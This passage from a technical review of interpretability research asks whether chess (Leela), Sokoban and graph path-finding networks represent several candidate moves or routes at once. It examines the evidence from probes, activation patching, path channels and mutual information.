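Two different moves can share a target square. If White also had a bishop that could reach g4, patching g4 would disturb whatever the network represented about both "bishop takes g4" and "knight takes g4". The starting square would tell the two apart, but both studies found that patching starting squares has little direct effect. The probe of Jenner and colleagues has a second step that predicts the third move's starting square, but no experiment has tested whether Leela uses that pairing of start and target.

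The ambiguity of the rook on h4 is a more serious worry, and it applies to Cruz's puzzles too. In the invented example, an undefended black rook stands on g4, and a network might well rate knight to f6 lower if its representation of this fact were weakened. In the knight sacrifice, the corrupted board differs on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. The patch could bring to h4 either a plan to put the rook there that no longer works, or just the fact that the path from h4 to the king is no longer clear.

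Leela's squares do carry facts of this kind. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a later Leela network's activations into many sparse features and finds some that are active on particular squares. One marks opposing pieces that a pawn can take, and 97 per cent of the activations checked fitted that description. Others mark the squares a knight or bishop can reach, or those from which the opponent's queen threatens mate. In the last layer, by contrast, some features mark the start and target squares of the move the network is about to play. Monroe and colleagues found features for forks and pins in a related network that predicts human moves. These features are most active on the squares involved. A patch replaces the whole vector at a square, so it swaps all such features at once and can't show which of them mattered.

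A corrupted board that spoils only one line would help show what the activation at g4 represents. Suppose an experimenter adds a black pawn on g7 to the invented position. Black can now capture a knight that lands on f6, so line B fails, but the rook on g4 is still loose and line A still works. The activation at g4 should hardly change if it represents the loose rook, but if it represents winning the rook by way of f6, it should change a good deal while the activation at c8 stays much the same. Cruz's puzzles can't provide this comparison because every corrupted board had to spoil both lines, a sensible requirement for keeping the lines comparable.

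Requiring even odds also limits the result. A network that gives two moves a probability of 0.45 each has hardly rejected either, so showing that it represents both is little evidence about whether it represents moves it has nearly ruled out. The odds are also less even than they sound, since Cruz reports that the two probabilities differ by a non-negligible amount in about half to two thirds of the puzzles.

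*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), has better evidence about alternatives that Leela does not choose. It repeats the single-line tests on 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but another move ranks first in the final output. The third-move square of the correct line still had an outsized effect on the odds of the correct move, even though Leela did not choose it. Removing the single L12H12 weight cut the move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and in one of them lowered its probability from 5.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent. A probe identified the third move of the unchosen line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles that Leela solved.

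So information about a line can remain in the activations, and affect the output, when Leela plays something else. This is strong evidence against the idea that the earlier probes merely worked out a continuation of whatever Leela had chosen. However, the probe starts from the activation at the correct first move's square, so it only has to find what comes next. The alternatives are also unusual, because each is objectively the best move and ranked first at some point inside the network. A mediocre move that never gets above 2 per cent might leave no comparable trace. Sandmann and colleagues also didn't patch the line Leela chose to see whether the unchosen one would take over, so their tests don't show that the two lines compete.

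Cruz's evidence also doesn't establish that Leela represents both candidates at once, because the published curves are averages over puzzles. The curve for 123425 appears to rest on 71 puzzles, and it would look much the same if Leela represented only line A in some of them and only line B in the others. An experimenter would need to find both effects in the same position to show that the two candidates are present together.

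Jenner described an informal trial of this sort to Filan. He and his colleagues set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a mating attack, and they tracked Leela's value output, its estimate of the chances of winning, drawing and losing. When they interfered with either move alone, the estimate stayed high. When they interfered with both, it dropped by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner likened this to a logical "or", in which one working attack is enough. This is the expected result if the activations represented both attacks on a single input, and averaging can't explain it. But the team tried it on only a few positions and never published it, because they had no reliable way to find many such puzzles. The result also concerns Leela's evaluation of the position, and a network could judge that a position is winning for two reasons without weighing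 the two moves against each other.

### Search or multi-move patterns

In an online discussion of the original study, a critic accepted the measurements but rejected people's interpretation of them. The critic argued that Leela has learned a huge number of patterns, some of which span several moves. For instance, it might learn that knight to g6 is often strong when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. A pattern with those conditions has to use information about h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it and make the knight move less likely, even though the network had not followed the moves through and assessed the resulting position.

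The critic argues that real look-ahead should work on combinations unlike any in training, because it builds them from single moves, whereas a learned pattern works only where training has supplied enough examples. The critic tried to test this with composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games, and found 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela chose that move a little more than half the time. It did no worse on longer mates than on shorter ones, although calculation usually gets harder with depth. Its estimated chance of winning was only about 40 per cent in the mating problems it solved and about 30 per cent in those it missed, without the jump in confidence that finding a forced mate should produce. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation contributes little to Leela's strength, but allowed that a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead would also fit the results.

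Jenner's main reply was that these problems may be too hard for Leela. It could get the first move right because the move looks natural, without having found the mate. The original study had removed such puzzles by discarding those the weak network could solve. He also doubted that pattern matching can be sharply separated from a general procedure. A pattern might apply to one set of squares, to any rook mate on the h-file, or to any rook mate, and each step makes it more like a general procedure. He thought Leela was far from both a lookup table and a brute-force search, and agreed that most of its parameters probably store patterns. But he thought the same heads doing similar work across many positions pointed to something more general than narrow patterns.

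Cruz's later results give that last point some support. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move of a line, and to a small extent from the seventh, when the moves land in a similar arrangement of squares. If Leela had learned a separate pattern for every tactic, it isn't obvious why one head would do this at several distances. But Leela's behaviour varies a lot between types of puzzle, which fits a collection of special cases better than one algorithm. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

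The composed problems are weaker evidence against look-ahead than they appear. They test only the network's output, and Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions in which the activations contain a working solution that the output doesn't follow. So the network could have computed a mating line but given it little weight, even when it estimates a low chance of winning. The critic also suggested an experiment that would be harder to explain away, which is to train a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, but leave one tactic out of the examples of mate. If the network looks ahead, it should still recognise mates that use the missing tactic, because it can predict the moves and assess the final position.

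The dispute matters less for the narrower question of whether the network represents candidate moves. Without any general search, a network could have one stored pattern for the fork on e7 and another for the fork on f6, each raising the score of its own move. Both could be active on the same input, and patching either could make the other move more likely. Whether those two activations would amount to candidate moves depends on what makes them change. Suppose a black pawn were added on g7, where it could capture on f6. If the f6 pattern stayed active, it would be detecting the shape of a fork, but if it switched off while the e7 pattern stayed the same, it would be much harder to describe as a fact about the board.

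## Sokoban: two box paths active at the same time

Cruz's results for Leela are averages over puzzles, so they don't establish that the network ever represents two candidate moves in the same position. A much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban provides clearer evidence. In one level, researchers found that the network's activations represented two routes for the same box at once, and saw one suppress the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

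Sokoban is played on a grid of floor and walls. In the training levels, the player moves up, down, left or right within an 8 × 8 area and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. It therefore helps to plan a box's route before pushing it.

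The network is a DRC(3,3), or Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in simulator of the game and no search program. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and published a version with 1.29 million parameters, about 1 per cent as many as Leela.

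DRC(3,3) has three layers, each with 32 grids of numbers called channels. Each channel has one number for every square of the board. Kernels, which are small tables of weights applied identically across the board, compute a square's new value from the old values at that square and its neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Unlike a transformer, the network is recurrent, meaning it carries the contents of its channels from one tick to the next and from one move to the next, so it can develop a route over several moves. Giving it extra time by holding the player still for six steps at the start raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, from 76.6 per cent.

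### One direction per square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and used linear probes to look for its plans. For each square, one probe was trained to predict which way the player would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). Another was trained to predict from which side the player would next step onto it. Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer.

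The researchers scored the probes by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect probe. In the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe that received the board itself, including the eight neighbouring squares, scored at most 0.42. The network's activations therefore contain information about future pushes that a linear probe can't get from the nearby layout. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the probes for the player's moves to four other recurrent Sokoban networks and follows how their plans develop over successive moves.

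To test whether the network uses these directions, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each level with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player to walk in the first set and for a box in the second. They added the relevant probe's vector for "never" on the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. In the final layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials in the first set and push the box the long way in 80.6 per cent in the second. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The encoded directions clearly influence behaviour. But the edit itself added the start of the long route and marked the short one as unused, so its success doesn't show that the network had represented the long route beforehand.

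The probes are also poorly suited to finding alternatives. A probe gives one answer per square, so it can't show that both "down" and "right" are present. Its training labels come from what the player eventually did, so a route the network represents and then drops counts as an error. Bush and colleagues found levels in which the decoded route for a box first ran through an unusable corridor, then changed to a longer way round. This is good evidence that the network revises plans, but it shows one plan replacing another rather than two active at the same time.

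The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes. They saw plans change, but found no sign of several plans present at once and no mechanism for comparing them. In one level with two equally good paths, the player walked three steps to the right, came back and went left. The network may have represented both paths from the start, or it may have dropped its only plan and made another.

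### Path channels

The case for simultaneous routes comes from later work that mostly does without probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network and found that many of them each stand for a direction. A strong activation in a "down" channel at some square means that the player will push a box down when one is there. A route of two pushes down and two to the right therefore appears as two active squares in a down channel and two in a right channel. (Some channels use negative values for this, and some are displaced by a square or two from the board.)

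The researchers call 59 of the channels path channels. Twenty of these hold box movements, ten hold the player's movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the remaining 37, eight mostly mark targets and other objects, eight extract the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test whether this division matters, the researchers ran an ablation in which they repeatedly erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier computation, but let the network refill them with whatever it could compute afresh. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37. The gap isn't just due to the larger number of path channels, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The path channels evidently carry most of the information the network needs from earlier computation. The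 ablation can't show whether that includes rejected routes, because losing the chosen route alone would do similar damage.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels directly in 10,000 situations from ordinary levels. They counted an edit as successful if it could make the player switch to a move they had targeted. For comparison, they list the 2024 study's scores from editing along the directions its probes had learned.

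| What the researchers edited | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels, player's square | 98.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5 |
| Probe for player movements | 20.7 |

The next-move channels have the highest scores but are the least informative about candidates because, much like logits, they indicate a move without anything that follows from it. For box movements, the channels beat the probe by only 3.8 points, and the margins of error overlap. The difference is much larger for the player's movements. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The main advantage of reading channels when looking for alternatives is that "down" and "right" have separate numbers at every square, so both can be high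 at once.

### How a route grows and shrinks

The network builds a route from both ends. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels at a few nearby squares, which form short segments of the route. Other kernels then extend these segments. In a rightward channel, one kernel extends the route forwards from the box by passing activation to the next square on the right, and another extends it backwards from the target by passing activation to the left. Turning kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, such as from right to down. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a segment in a straight line, so a segment tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

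The kernels thus encode the effect of a push, such as that a box pushed to the right ends up one square to the right. This satisfies the first working condition for a candidate, that its content should include the action's consequences. A chain of active squares shows where the box would go, while a single active square indicates little more than a push.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the role of these kernels by strengthening them. On boards much larger than those in training, activation fades before a long route is complete, and the unmodified network solves zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15. After the researchers made the weights that update the channels 20% larger, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25.

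Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. These values stop a route from growing through a wall. They can also remove a dead end, because the extension kernels carry negative values along a route as well as positive ones. In one large level, a segment growing backwards from the target reached a junction. The straight branch was stronger and grew first, then turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall towards the junction and weakened that branch. The other branch then grew and met the segment coming from the box.

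When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the dead-end path stayed active and the network's route ran through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at places where part of a route was about to lose more than half its activation next to a square with negative values. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for pushes more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9 per cent in channels for nearer pushes. The lower figure would make sense if competition between directions also reduces activation for nearby pushes.

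Once a box route has formed, other kernels copy it into the player's channels, shifted to the squares where the player must stand to push the box. These channels also compute the player's path to the box. The next-move channels then extract the direction at the player's current square, and the final layers convert that direction into a move. A box route therefore affects the output through steps that the researchers could trace.

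### Two equally good routes

To see the competition between routes, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. By the second tick, both routes are visible in the channels, and the down and right activations are about equal at the box's square. The extension kernels lengthen both routes over the next few ticks, but by the sixth tick the down activation is stronger at the box's square. The activation for the other route then fades.

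The cause is a set of negative weights between the channels for different directions. At each square, an active down channel lowers the right channel, and the reverse. Each direction also supports itself. A toy version with invented numbers shows how a small lead becomes a complete victory:

new down = 1.5 × down − right

new right = 1.5 × right − down

Suppose that "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and that any negative result becomes zero. After one update they are 0.4 and 0.15, and after two, 0.45 and 0. Without the subtracted terms, they would be 0.9 and 0.75 after one update, and neither would fall to zero. The real network has more complicated equations, and its weights are not symmetric. "Down" strengthens itself more than "right" strengthens itself, so "down" is the one that stays active when the two start equal.

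In the decisive test, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the down and right channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active. In their slides on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they describe the result as a failure to select a plan.

This is stronger evidence for distinct, competing candidates than anything from Leela. Both routes appear in a single run on a single level, so averaging can't have produced the effect. Reconstruction isn't a plausible explanation either, because the researchers didn't use a trained probe. They read the second route directly from the channels that hold ordinary plans, before the network had settled on the first. Path-channel activations also don't have to sum to one, unlike output probabilities, where a rise in one always lowers the others. Activation for one direction lowers activation for the other because of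 particular learned weights, and the effect disappears when those weights are removed.

The result also helps with the ambiguity of the rook on h4, where an activation might represent a fact about the board instead of a move. If the activation for "right" represented only the fact that the box can reach the target by going right first, it should stay on after "down" wins, because that fact remains true as long as the box hasn't moved. The activation instead fades when "down" wins and persists when the researchers remove the competition between the two, as expected if it represents a candidate.

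In a further experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the candidates themselves. They took a level with a route of 13 squares on the left and one of 7 on the right, and wrote both into the network's starting activations with two squares missing from each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with more activation and suppressed the shorter one. When the researchers left out three squares on the left and two on the right, the shorter route won, so a small change in how complete one candidate is can decide which survives.

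This experiment also shows how crudely the network evaluates routes. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in training, yet the path channels don't encode a route's length. Short routes normally win because they are completed sooner, so candidates can compete without a good measure of their value. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the network as a real example of an optimizer produced by training, in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, with path activation as a rough measure of value. The label is debatable because that paper requires the system to represent its objective, and much of this network's preference for short routes comes from how quickly they are completed.

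Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Most of the networks also showed the expected inhibition between directions, so the competition does not depend on a single training run. In the main network, this inhibition appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. The evidence that two routes can be active at once is narrower, because it comes from a level designed to produce a near tie. It would be useful to know how often a second route appears in ordinary levels, and how strong it gets when it is clearly worse.

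The losing route's representation may also not last long. Bush and colleagues changed some levels while their network was playing. When they put a wall across the planned route, the network found another way in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a better route, it switched in only three of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. That would fit a process in which the chosen route's representation suppresses the others, leaving nothing in the activations to update when a rejected route improves.

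The fourth working condition is that a candidate should change when its own option changes and the rest of the situation does not. The experiments with walls show that routes respond to obstacles, but nobody has tested this condition by blocking only the losing route in the level with two equal routes. An experimenter could place a wall on the right-then-down route and read the channels during the first few ticks. The activation along that route should weaken, while the activation along the other should stay at least as strong.

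### Two paths that cross

So far "route" and "candidate" have meant the same thing, but the network stores directions at individual squares, and following those directions produces a route. The distinction doesn't matter in the level with two equal routes, because they share only their first and last squares, so the direction selected at the box's square determines the rest of the route.

It does matter when two routes meet on the way. Suppose that a box starts in the top left of a 3 × 3 block, with open floor all round, and that its target is in the bottom right. The network represents two routes:

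- Route A: down, right, right, down.
- Route B: right, down, down, right.

They cross at the centre, where A continues right and B continues down. The path channels would contain these directions:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | box: ↓ and → | ↓ | |
| Row 2 | → | ↓ and → | ↓ |
| Row 3 | | → | target |

The arrows allow two choices at the start and two at the centre, which gives four routes. Besides A and B, the map fits "down, right, down, right" and "right, down, right, down", which each combine the first half of one original route with the second half of the other. If the network represented those two routes instead of A and B, the map would be the same, so we can't tell from the directions alone which pair of plans the network is comparing. With a second crossing, the map would fit eight routes.

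The difference can matter in Sokoban because the player must stand above a box to push it down. In a cramped level, the player may be unable to get there after pushing the box in from the left. A combined route could then fail even though every arrow in it belongs to a route that works.

The extension kernels might partly make up for the missing information. Straight kernels are stronger than turning ones, so activation that enters the centre from the left mainly supports continuing to the right. If "down" won at the start, route A would therefore tend to win at the centre too. But this general preference for straight lines would not record which halves belong together. If the network had started with the two routes that turn at the centre, the same preference would favour the wrong continuation.

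The network could also keep the routes apart by putting them in different channels, since it has six channels for pushing boxes down and six for pushing them right. Taufeeque and colleagues give two other reasons for the duplicate channels. Kernels move activation only one square at a time, so having channels for the same direction in several layers lets a route grow faster. Some channels also represent later pushes than others. Their results don't suggest that any channel belongs to a particular route. To represent whole plans that cross, the network would need to give each route its own channels or link each plan's steps in some other way.

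The safest description of the unit is therefore a push from a particular square, which the kernels link to the pushes before and after it. When two routes stay apart, the linked pushes form two distinct candidate plans. When routes cross, the evidence supports competing directions at each shared square, but not competing whole plans. An experimenter could test for whole plans by weakening the activation for route A's first push and checking whether activations beyond the crossing fall for route A but not for route B.

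### Pushes that come later

Two directions that are active at the same square aren't always alternatives. The player might push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down from that square. Both pushes belong to a single plan, but a single map of directions would make them look like alternatives.

The network separates the two box paths by time. Its short-term channels mainly represent pushes within the next ten steps or so, and its long-term channels represent pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps away. In the example, "right" is active in a short-term channel while "down" is active in a long-term one. The negative connections used to select one direction over another operate among the short-term channels, so the activation for "right" doesn't suppress the one for "down".

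Taufeeque and colleagues found that, until the first box moves on, the short-term right channel inhibits the short-term down channel, even though the long-term down channel is already feeding activation into the latter. After the push to the right, the inhibition ends and the short-term down channel becomes active. The first push thus allows the second, whereas in the level with two equal routes, the direction that prevailed eliminated the other.

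The same caution applies to routes on different parts of the board. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend routes for several boxes during a single tick, but the player has to push all four boxes to finish the level, so these routes are usually parts of one solution. Two routes are alternatives only if the player can't complete both, for example when both lead to the same target. In the examples of this, the network later sent one of the boxes to a different target.

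## Graph path-finding: routes stored at token positions

In the Sokoban network, every square of the board has its own activations, so two routes can be active in different places at once. A transformer that reads a graph as text could store routes in a similar way. Its prompt lists the graph's edges as pairs of nodes, such as "C G, A B, S D", followed by a goal and a starting node. Each node name has its own token position, so pieces of many routes can accumulate across the prompt, including routes the network doesn't take. Researchers have found such pieces, but most look more like facts about the graph than candidate routes.

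A small graph is enough to show how this works. It has eight nodes and two branches:

S → A → B → C → G

S → D → E → F

The network starts at S and has to reach G, so its first step should be to A and not to D.

### Chaining back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on random trees of 16 nodes, in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. Given a list of edges, the root and a goal at the tip of a branch, the network writes out the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. There are far too many possible trees for it to do this by memory. It also can't write down intermediate steps, so it must work out which branch contains the goal before it names the first node after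 the root.

In the first layer, attention copies the start of each edge to the position where the edge ends. For the edge "C G", the position of G then contains both names. A linear probe could read the whole edge from that position with an F1 of 1.00, against 0.19 at the position of the edge's start, which comes earlier in the prompt and can't draw on what follows. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the node most recently added there, and adds that edge's start. In the small graph, the last position would fill up like this:

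| After layer | Nodes at the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | G |
| 2 | C, G |
| 3 | B, C, G |
| 4 | A, B, C, G |
| 5 | S, A, B, C, G |

The network can now pick A, the node right after S. It never uses D, E or F in the calculation, because a node can have several children but only one parent, so there is no choice to make on the way up. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of transformers that write out their steps, relies on the same asymmetry. These transformers have to find the path from goal to root first and then reverse it. A network that works this way looks several steps ahead but doesn't compare candidates.

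Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing the output of a layer's attention head with its output on another tree that had the same node at the same distance above the goal. If the head in layer 3 passes on only the node two steps above the goal, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed nearly as well after the swap. On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers but not the last two.

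Five layers of climbing can cover only five steps, so for longer paths the network also chains backwards from other nodes, at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Suppose one of them holds P → Q → R, while the last position holds R → T → goal. Both pieces contain R, so a later layer can join them and move several steps up the tree at once.

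A linear probe read the expected piece of path from the register positions after layer 4 with an F1 of 0.93. Replacing the activations at these positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect at five, and a large effect on longer paths. The network therefore uses the stored pieces mainly when chaining back from the goal cannot cover the whole path.

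### When a stored piece is a candidate

Some of the stored pieces will belong to branches that the network doesn't take. In the small graph, a register position might start from E and add D and S, which gives S → D → E. A probe could read this piece, and it might look like an unchosen alternative because it is part of a route that the network doesn't take.

The timing is evidence against treating these routes as candidate plans. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network computes them before the goal appears in the prompt, so they are the same whatever the goal is. For example, S → D → E begins the correct route if the goal is F but leads to a dead end if the goal is G. The starting nodes aren't tailored to the problem either. In a sample of 1,000 trees, position 36 usually started from node 6, except when node 6 was a leaf (a node with no children) or came later in the prompt. The network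 seems to be storing facts that may be useful later.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in small grids and branching mazes. The prompt begins with a record of earlier exploration and ends with the agent's current location. This network also stores intermediate results at the token positions of the record and reads them when it has to act. These results can depend on where the agent found a reward but not on where it is now, so the network can't have computed them for the current choice.

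The stored pieces meet some of the working criteria for candidates. Each has its own position, so an experimenter can change one without changing the others, and each should change if someone alters the edges it contains. But there is no evidence that they compete. For S → D → E to count as a candidate, the network would have to use it in the current choice to raise or lower the chance of stepping to D. One useful test is to change the goal while keeping the edges the same, which should strengthen or weaken a candidate as its prospects change but leave a stored fact about the graph unchanged.

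The closest thing to a list of options in this network is a fallback it uses on long paths. In the last two layers, the network raises the logits of the current node's children that are not leaves. Probes at the last position recovered the children with an F1 of 0.98 after layer 6, and identified which were leaves with an F1 of 0.96. After layer 4, the F1 for children was zero.

The calculation behind this is very simple. The heads ignore edges that leave the current node. Every other edge raises the logit of the node where it starts and lowers the logit of the node where it ends. If each edge counts for one point, the small graph gives these totals when the network is at S:

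- A and D: +1
- B, C and E: 0
- F and G: −1

A and D rank highest because each is one step from S and has a child of its own. The result is a list of possible next steps, with a rough check that the path can continue from each. Like the move logits in TaxiGPT, it includes no information about where the steps lead, so it isn't a list of candidates.

### Growing sets of reachable nodes

Working backwards is harder when a node can have several parents. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such graphs, with edges that have a direction and never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network has to predict only the next node. The researchers built the training graphs so that shortcuts wouldn't help, and included many that required the network to look far ahead. A six-layer network trained this way solved nearly all the test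 graphs. Unlike in the network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, every position in this one can use information from every other.

Saparov and colleagues propose that the position of each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it. In every layer, attention finds a node at the edge of this set, and the network adds that node's own set. An ideal version would proceed like this on the small graph:

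| Position | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, D | A, B, D, E | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
| A | B | B, C | B, C, G |
| B | C | C, G | C, G |
| C | G | G | G |
| D | E | E, F | E, F |
| E | F | F | F |

After three layers, the set at A contains the goal and the set at D doesn't, so the network should go to A. The sets can cover one step after the first layer, two after the second, four after the third and eight after the fourth, while chaining backwards adds only one step per layer. The trained networks didn't always merge the largest sets available, so their sets' reach didn't always grow this fast. A network could also store at each position the nodes from which that position's node can be reached.

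It is simpler to describe the sets as a table of what leads where than as candidates, with the network looking up the entries for A and D when it has to choose. The sets at A and D look much like candidates, since each has its own position and contains what follows from one of the two available steps. But the network would store the same kind of set at B and E, which aren't available from S.

A set also doesn't specify a route. Suppose A leads to both B and C, and each of these leads directly to G. The set at A is still B, C and G, as in the table, but there are now two short routes instead of one long one. Deleting the edge from B to G removes one of the routes but leaves the set at A unchanged, because G is still reachable through C. The set at B would lose G, so it would reflect the deletion, but no single position represents the whole route.

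To test their account, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights on 2,000 graphs and recorded which changes noticeably affected the network's answer. They used these to reconstruct how information moved between positions. They counted a graph as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information from every node on the correct path to the last position. The method explained almost all the graphs for the trained networks but did not find the algorithm in an untrained one.

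This is good evidence for merging along the correct path but much weaker evidence about the other branches, because the method discards operations that don't contribute to the answer, and the criterion checks only nodes between the start and the goal. Saparov and colleagues assume that the network builds sets at all the other nodes too. Confirming this would require reading or editing the activations at a node like D. The mechanism may also be limited to small graphs, since training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and larger networks didn't help.

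A representation that depends on both the goal and the current node would come closer to a list of candidates. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction of one. One attention head computes a number for each child of the current node, and the number is positive only if the goal lies within a set distance of that child. Another head marks which nodes are children, and a third counts previous visits. With the distance set at three steps, A would get a positive number in the small graph and D would get zero. If the goal changed from G to F and the edges stayed the same, D would get a positive number and A would get zero. Finding these numbers in a trained network would be much stronger evidence that it represents the available steps as options.

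### Information about an unused path

In all these examples, the unchosen branch is a wrong one. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked whether a network also retains information about a second path that would have worked. They trained transformers with the design of GPT-3 Small on graphs with two correct paths from node 1 to node 2. Each path passes through two other nodes in the short graphs and four in the long ones. Every graph also has at least one decoy (the short graphs have two), a path of the same length that leaves node 1 but ends somewhere else. The paths share no nodes apart from the start and, for the correct paths, the goal. A short graph might contain:

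- 1 – a – b – 2 (correct)
- 1 – c – d – 2 (correct)
- 1 – e – f – g (decoy)

If the network answers "1 a b 2", the correct path it did not use is c – d. The researchers asked whether the activations before the answer contain more information about this path than about the decoy.

The activations for a short graph consist of about 590,000 numbers, too many to compare directly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress them into one of 256 codes, chosen so that a decoder could reconstruct the original activations as accurately as possible. Similar activations get the same code. For the short graphs, they compressed each path into one of 512 codes in the same way.

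They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which is how much one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(activations; path) = H(path) − H(path | activations)

The mutual information between the activation code and a path is one bit if knowing the code narrows the path from eight equally likely options to four. Using only graphs the network had solved, the researchers divided the mutual information for the unused correct path by that for the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations carry more information about the unused path than about the decoy.

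| Training | Graphs | Ratio | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Short | 7.60 | 92 |
| Predict the next token | Long | 1.45 | 60 |
| Predict the next two tokens | Short | 6.29 | 88 |
| Predict the next two tokens | Long | 1.82 | 85 |

The ratios are all above 1, and far above it on short graphs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the networks preserve information about correct answers they don't give. The result is weakest for next-token training on long graphs, where accuracy is 60 per cent. A network that picked one of the three main paths at random and followed it to the end would reach the goal two-thirds of the time, so this accuracy is not evidence that the network can tell the decoy from the correct paths. On short graphs, which have two decoys, the same strategy would succeed only half the time.

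Even the high ratios don't show that the network represents the unused path as an alternative, because the unused path is a correct route through the graph and the decoy isn't. A network that worked backwards from the goal, node 2, would immediately reach its only neighbours, b and d, but wouldn't reach e or f. Its activations would then contain more information about the unused path than about the decoy, even if they recorded only which nodes are close to the goal. The networks may well work this way. On short graphs, the activations from before the answer contained more information about the second of the two middle nodes than about the first, which the researchers compare to solving the problem backwards.

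Reconstruction is also possible, although the method doesn't train a probe to find the unused path. The way the network chooses a path can make the chosen path correlate with the unused one. Suppose the network always takes the correct path whose first node has the lower label, and its activations encode only that node. Labels run from 3 to 28, so if the chosen node is 20, the unused path's first node must be between 21 and 28. The decoy's first node could still have almost any label.

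Over all possible labels, this code would carry 0.44 bits about the unused path's first node and 0.06 bits about the decoy's, a ratio of 7.6. The match with the measured ratio is a coincidence, and a real network's preferences are unlikely to be so strict. But the example shows that the ratio can be this high even when the activations contain nothing about the unused path beyond what follows from the chosen one. A better measure would be I(activations; unused path | chosen path), the information the activations give about the unused path once the chosen path is known.

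Mutual information can only be computed across many graphs, so a better measure of this kind would still have the averaging problem that limits Cruz's results for Leela. Suppose a network represents only one path at a time but sometimes switches to the other before it answers. On the graphs where it switches, its earlier activations contain the path it doesn't use, so across the collection they carry information about both chosen and unused paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives insight only on average and can't be used to interpret individual prompts.

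The codes are also too coarse to answer this question for a single graph. Each code has 256 possible values, so it can carry at most 8 bits, but specifying the two middle nodes of a path in order takes log₂(26 × 25), or about 9.3 bits. A single code can't fully identify even one path, let alone two.

### Two reach plans in the averages, one in single trials

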